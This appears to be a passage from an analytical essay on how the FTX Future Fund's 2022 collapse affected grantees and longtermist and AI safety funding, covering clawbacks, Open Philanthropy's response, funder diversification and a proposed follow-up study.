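Five senior officials of the fund resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. *Crypto company's collapse strands scientists* (Service, 2022) quotes their warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that about $90 million of promised grants would never arrive (*Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*). The fund had committed over $210 million by 1 September (ChainCatcher, *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million*, 2022). If that was still roughly the total in November, grantees lost about two fifths of what the fund had promised them.

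Korbinian Kettnaker was one of them. He had started a four-year PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022. The fund had promised him $158,000, but the money had not arrived when FTX collapsed. His college gave him until 31 January to find another source, but he found none and left on 1 February. Howcroft counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000 each, and over $13 million for university-linked projects. Those figures come from the fund's announcements, so they include money that had already arrived.

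#### Money that had already arrived

Grantees who had already been paid risked a clawback, in which a bankrupt estate recovers money it paid out before the bankruptcy. Howcroft explains that American law exposes payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy to such claims, which here meant payments since mid-August. The estate also recovered older grants. GiveWell, which recommends charities, had forwarded a $1.5 million FTX grant in May 2022. Two years later it repaid $625,000, half of the grant minus costs, from its unrestricted funds. The estate had asked the intermediary that handled the grant to repay the other half.

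The estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 donations from across FTX, not only from the Future Fund. By 2024 they had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to a report by an independent, court-appointed examiner that Molly cites in the forum post *FTX Examiner Report*. The lawyers had concluded that the smallest grants were not worth pursuing, and a court filing discussed in *habryka's quick takes* similarly described suing many small recipients as uneconomical. However, Molly knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received letters asking for the money. A student in early 2023 could not have known what the lawyers would decide about small grants a year later.

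This fear kept some grantees from spending money they still had. 1Day Sooner, a pandemic preparedness group, had received $350,000 in August 2022 and told Bloomberg that it had no immediate plans to spend it. Researchers in the natural experiments could at least keep spending grants they had already received, whereas the losses from the Future Fund's collapse included the unpaid $90 million, the repayments, and an unknown amount that sat in bank accounts while grantees waited.

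Some organisations returned money because they thought they should. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of aligning AI, had received $1.25 million. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever the legal position. It set the sum aside and had returned it, minus expenses, by 2024. ARC admitted that this was easy for it because most of the money was unspent and other supporters were willing to replace it. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) also returned all of its FTX money after settlement proceedings.

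The largest known repayment came from Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed several effective altruism organisations. Its *EV updates* gives the sum as $26,786,503, everything the two charities had received from FTX in 2022. Effective Ventures then decided to turn its projects into separate legal entities, partly to make them more resilient. The projects had different staff and aims but shared one legal structure, so a claim over one project's grant could threaten the others. A field with many funders can also have this weakness.

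### Open Philanthropy's response

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but on the day the Future Fund's team resigned, it paused most new commitments in its "longtermist" areas (AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism community-building). Karnofsky (2022), who led its work in those areas at the time, announced the pause in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*. The organisation would honour existing commitments and still consider urgent requests, but it needed to decide how many of FTX's grantees it could afford to support.

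It also opened a call for applications from those grantees. It would judge them by the same standard as everyone else, though it would take the benefits of stability into account. People who had received FTX money but wanted to set it aside so they could return it could also apply.

Open Philanthropy's available assets also lost almost half their value during 2022, according to its review of that year. This was partly because Meta's shares fell, though Karnofsky warned that people overestimated how much of the donors' wealth was in those shares. So the field's two largest funders both lost a lot of money in the same year, for mostly separate reasons.

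Open Philanthropy's wealth fell, but it recommended over $650 million in grants across all causes in 2022, up from roughly $400 million the year before, and expected to recommend over $700 million in 2023. It scaled back its plans, however, for example by giving $350 million instead of $500 million to charities GiveWell recommends.

#### A higher bar for everyone

The pause ended around the turn of the year, after about seven weeks. Karnofsky's team had ranked nearly all of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some grants by FTX-associated funders, and sorted them into tiers. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, reported that 40% of Open Philanthropy's own grants, by value, would clearly have passed the new bar, and another 30% would have passed under some conditions. His best single estimate of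 the share that would have passed was 55%.

The higher bar reflected more applicants competing for Open Philanthropy's money, not a cut in its giving, since total longtermist spending was supposed to stay flat or rise. If its budget was fixed, rescuing a Future Fund project meant turning down another that it would once have supported. Karnofsky expected to end support for more existing grantees than usual, although he wanted to give them time to plan. FTX's collapse therefore probably reduced funding for some people who had never received FTX money.

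This makes it easy to overestimate how much Open Philanthropy replaced. Suppose the Future Fund had given $10 million to ten projects, and Open Philanthropy took over all ten but cut $10 million from its other grants in the field. The replacement rate would be 100% for the FTX grantees, but the field would still have lost $10 million, none of it replaced.

Karnofsky attributed the higher bar to FTX's collapse, his donors' losses and the growth of the longtermist community. He did not estimate how much each contributed. The higher bar is therefore evidence of what happens when one funder collapses while another loses money, but it does not measure the effect of losing a single funder.

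Commenters on his first announcement disagreed about what Open Philanthropy should do. One argued that it should spend more for about a year, since the abandoned projects already had staff and had passed one funder's review, and rescuing them would reassure future founders. Another replied that the Future Fund had probably accepted weaker projects when money was plentiful, and that some of these might never find another backer. He suggested three months of funding to help people move on.

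Both arguments are reasonable, and which is stronger depends on how much is lost when a team breaks up. A short grant is better for a weak project, but a good team may need more time to find a new funder. In the American biomedical labs, even temporary delays pushed some people out of research for good, which suggests being fairly generous with teams likely to find support.

### How the predictions did

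#### One funder or several

The known cases fit the prediction that groups with other funders would suffer less. Kettnaker had no other source of funding and lost his place within three months. ARC had other sources, including two Open Philanthropy grants in 2022. The second was for $1,250,000 over two years, and Open Philanthropy's grants list dates it to November 2022. This is the same sum that ARC later gave up, but the grant's description does not mention FTX, so the match may be a coincidence.

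The contrast between ARC and Kettnaker is large, but they also differed in other ways. ARC was an established organisation with most of its grant still in the bank, while Kettnaker was a first-year student who had not been paid. Journalists were also more likely to write about a student who had to leave Cambridge than about one who found another scholarship.

Lightcone Infrastructure is a less clear case. It had received about $4 million from FTX and had other large funders, but by the time of the collapse it had spent or committed almost all of the FTX money. It ran out of cash in early 2023. It closed the shared offices it ran but kept operating the forum LessWrong, and later said it was looking for funding while running a new grant programme, Lightspeed Grants. Having several funders apparently helped it survive but did not prevent a crisis. How much of a grant an organisation has already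 spent may matter almost as much as how many other grants it has.

Lightcone was still operating in 2026, when it launched Lightcone Commons. Longview Philanthropy, which had received the fund's largest staff-led grant ($15 million), had become the second-largest source of AI safety money. Ought was sponsoring a fund on Lightcone's platform. But organisations are much easier to trace than people, and a list of well-known names omits organisations that closed before many people had heard of them.

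#### Junior people

Many junior people were probably at risk, judging by the fund's own figures. Of its first 262 grants, 119 were for less than $50,000, and many of these helped students or people changing careers. Together the 119 grants came to only about $2 million, so they would barely affect an estimate of the total dollars lost.

Open Philanthropy paid $753,162 to help individual grantees with career transitions. This was more than a third of the $2 million, so it may have helped a good share of those who lost small grants. Open Philanthropy has not published how many people received the money or whether they stayed in their field. The prediction that junior staff would leave first, and often for good, is plausible here but untested.

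#### Timing

Kettnaker had 81 days between FTX's bankruptcy filing and his college's deadline. Open Philanthropy's pause covered more than half of that time, though urgent applications were exempt. This fits the prediction that the harm begins quickly and that replacement funding can come too late.

The fund's greatest strength was its speed, which may have made the harm from its collapse worse. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and recommended a grant so that the student could work full-time on biosecurity policy. The fund approved it within 24 hours, which allowed him to turn down an offer from a law firm. Fast grants let people take opportunities that would otherwise expire, but recipients may give up safer alternatives before they know how reliable the funder is. There is no record of how this student fared after the collapse in November.

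#### How much other funders replaced

The Future Fund was such a large funder of longtermist work as a whole that other funders were unlikely to replace it fully. Over the years to 2022, about 30% of Open Philanthropy's money had gone to longtermist areas. If that share held in 2022, Open Philanthropy gave those areas about $195 million that year. The Future Fund committed over $210 million in its first six months, so Open Philanthropy would have had to roughly double its longtermist giving to replace that money.

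Open Philanthropy planned to increase its total grants across all causes by only about $50 million in 2023. Even if all of that had gone to longtermist work, it would have replaced less than a quarter of what the Future Fund had committed in 2022. Open Philanthropy could also have moved money from global health to longtermist work, and was reconsidering the split between them. Still, the figures support the prediction that other funders would replace less than half of a large loss in the first few years.

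The answer for AI safety is much less clear. The Future Fund had given or promised roughly $30 million for it, and by 2024 Open Philanthropy alone was committing $168 million a year to AI safety and security. The field's total funding had more than recovered. But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, and interest in AI grew enormously. Donors who responded to that interest might have given just as much if FTX had survived, in which case their money did not replace the Future Fund's.

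Open Philanthropy has explicitly linked $753,162 in payments to FTX, less than 1% of the $90 million that grantees never received. Those payments cover only individuals' career transitions. Its records also include grants to affected organisations, but these have no common label, so the true total is higher by an unknown amount.

#### What the remaining funder preferred

Open Philanthropy would consider grantees only if their work fell within its focus areas. By mid-2022 the Future Fund had made 167 grants worth about $84 million in the three areas that matched Open Philanthropy's longtermist programmes, and 95 grants worth about $48 million in other areas. These other areas included economic growth, space governance, relations between great powers, and institutions that help people reason and make forecasts.

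If only the first group had found new support, the effective number of areas, calculated from their shares of the money, would have fallen from about 5.9 to 2.9. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the categories overlap. For instance, the $15 million for Longview counted as "other", although Longview supported many causes that Open Philanthropy also cared about.

AI was inside the boundary, so this mechanism was less of a threat to alignment research as a whole than to unusual projects within the field. Staff now judged a regrantor's favourite idea by a stricter standard, often without the regrantor's knowledge of the applicant. The fund estimated that only about a fifth of the regranted money had depended on the regrantors' judgement, but we would expect that fifth to include the ideas a central funder would miss.

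Nobody seems to have listed the abandoned projects by topic, so it is impossible to tell whether alignment research lost an approach. Regranting survived as a method, since Manifund later adopted it. The effect of one funder's preferences is easier to see in 2024, when Good Ventures stopped funding several areas and Lightcone could no longer get grants from it.

### Was the second funder worth having?

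The collapse could suggest that alignment research needed more funders. It could also suggest the opposite, that having the Future Fund as a second funder made the field more fragile, because people built organisations and careers on money that turned out to be unsound. Open Philanthropy was still operating in 2023, so a field that had relied on it alone would have avoided the shock.

The funding-risk formula assumed that all funders are equally volatile, and FTX was clearly not as stable as a large foundation. Suppose an existing funder's budget typically swings by a fraction a each year, and a new, independent funder with a more volatile budget, which swings by b, joins and supplies a share w of the field's money. The variance of the field's total budget, relative to its size, changes from a² to

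(1 − w)²a² + w²b²

This is lower than before only if

b²/a² < (2 − w)/w

A new funder that supplies a tenth of the money can be more than four times as volatile as the old one and still make the field's budget steadier. If it supplies half, it can be only about 1.7 times as volatile. The limits are stricter if the two funders' budgets tend to fall together. The Future Fund supplied roughly half of the longtermist money in 2022 and went from its planned budget to nothing in under nine months, so it was almost certainly too volatile to make the field's budget steadier.

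A steadier budget is not always better, though. The field could have had a steady budget by turning down the Future Fund. If the fund committed about $210 million and failed to pay $90 million, grantees received about $120 million. The estate later collected about $70 million from all of FTX's charitable recipients. Even if all of that came from Future Fund grantees, they would have kept about $50 million as of 2024, some of which had already paid for research, courses and prizes.

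This sum leaves out the losses that came with the money. Organisations paid lawyers and spent time on settlements, and some people gave up other jobs or places. Much of the money may also have belonged to FTX's customers, so research may have benefited partly at their expense. The fund probably helped people who took short grants and received them promptly, but for Kettnaker it was probably worse than no offer at all.

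Grantees probably could not have known about the problems at FTX. Large professional investors with far greater resources had examined the company and put money into it, and a lawyer interviewed by Bloomberg thought nonprofits could not be expected to do better. Two organisations did turn the fund down, though neither would tell Bloomberg why. Our World in Data, a publisher of statistics, refused $7.5 million after starting its checks, and the research organisation MITRE refused $485,000. Karnofsky later wrote that in 2018 he had heard accusations that Bankman-Fried had misled people, but nothing close to what emerged in 2022.

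Grantees can protect themselves without judging a donor's honesty. They could ask for a year's money up front before leaving a job, keep a reserve, or treat a new funder's promises as less certain than an established one's. Funders could put several years of grants into a separate account that their creditors cannot reach, although this might not protect stolen money.

The Future Fund added a funder, which lowered the Herfindahl index, but it had one main donor whose wealth came from one company. Its collapse is therefore not evidence against funder diversity itself. It shows the risk of treating a large pledge from a new source as already diversified income.

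### A comparison that would settle more

The fund lasted less than nine months, so few people had depended on it for long, and many of its projects had barely begun. Losing it may have done less harm than losing a funder that had supported the same laboratories for a decade, or it may have done more, since new projects have smaller reserves and less established reputations. There was also no control group, because every grantee lost the funder on the same day.

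Researchers could still learn a lot by following individual grantees, both people and organisations. They would need to know what share of each grantee's income came from FTX in November 2022, how much of the grant had been paid by then, who else funded them, and how much they later returned. They would then check which grantees were still in the field after one, two and four years, and whether they were still working on the same topic. The main comparison would be between grantees with similar grants who had another funder and those who did not.

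The fund's design would help with this test, because its staff scored applications to the open call out of ten. About 340 scored at least six from their first reviewers, and the fund supported 18% of those, or roughly 60. The other 280 applicants never received a grant. If they were doing better by 2024 than the people the fund chose, that would be good evidence that an unreliable funder can be worse than none. Parker Whitfill suggested in a comment on the June update that the fund use its scores in a similar way to measure the effect of its grants.

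The fund had also partly randomised who became a regrantor with a budget and who could only recommend grants. Researchers could compare the projects the two groups supported to see whether those that depended on a regrantor's own judgement had more trouble finding another funder. That would show whether the collapse reduced idea diversity as well as funding.

The release of ChatGPT is a harder confounder to account for, but biosecurity could serve as a partial control. Biosecurity had received more money from the Future Fund than AI had and relied on the same remaining funder, but it did not get the surge of public interest that AI got after ChatGPT. If AI grantees recovered much faster than biosecurity grantees, that surge was probably part of the reason. The comparison would be imperfect because interest in biosecurity may have been fading after the pandemic.

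The sample would be small. Researchers would need about 80 people in each group to detect a difference between 80% and 60% staying in their field, by the usual statistical standards. The fund had made only 76 AI grants by mid-2022, so they would have to include later grants or other areas. The records are also scattered. The bankruptcy estate has the payment dates, and Open Philanthropy ranked some of the FTX grants in its review but never published the tiers. Beckstead and colleagues wrote that if they ran the open call again, they would consider asking applicants for more information about their other funding, so researchers would probably have to get much of this from the grantees.
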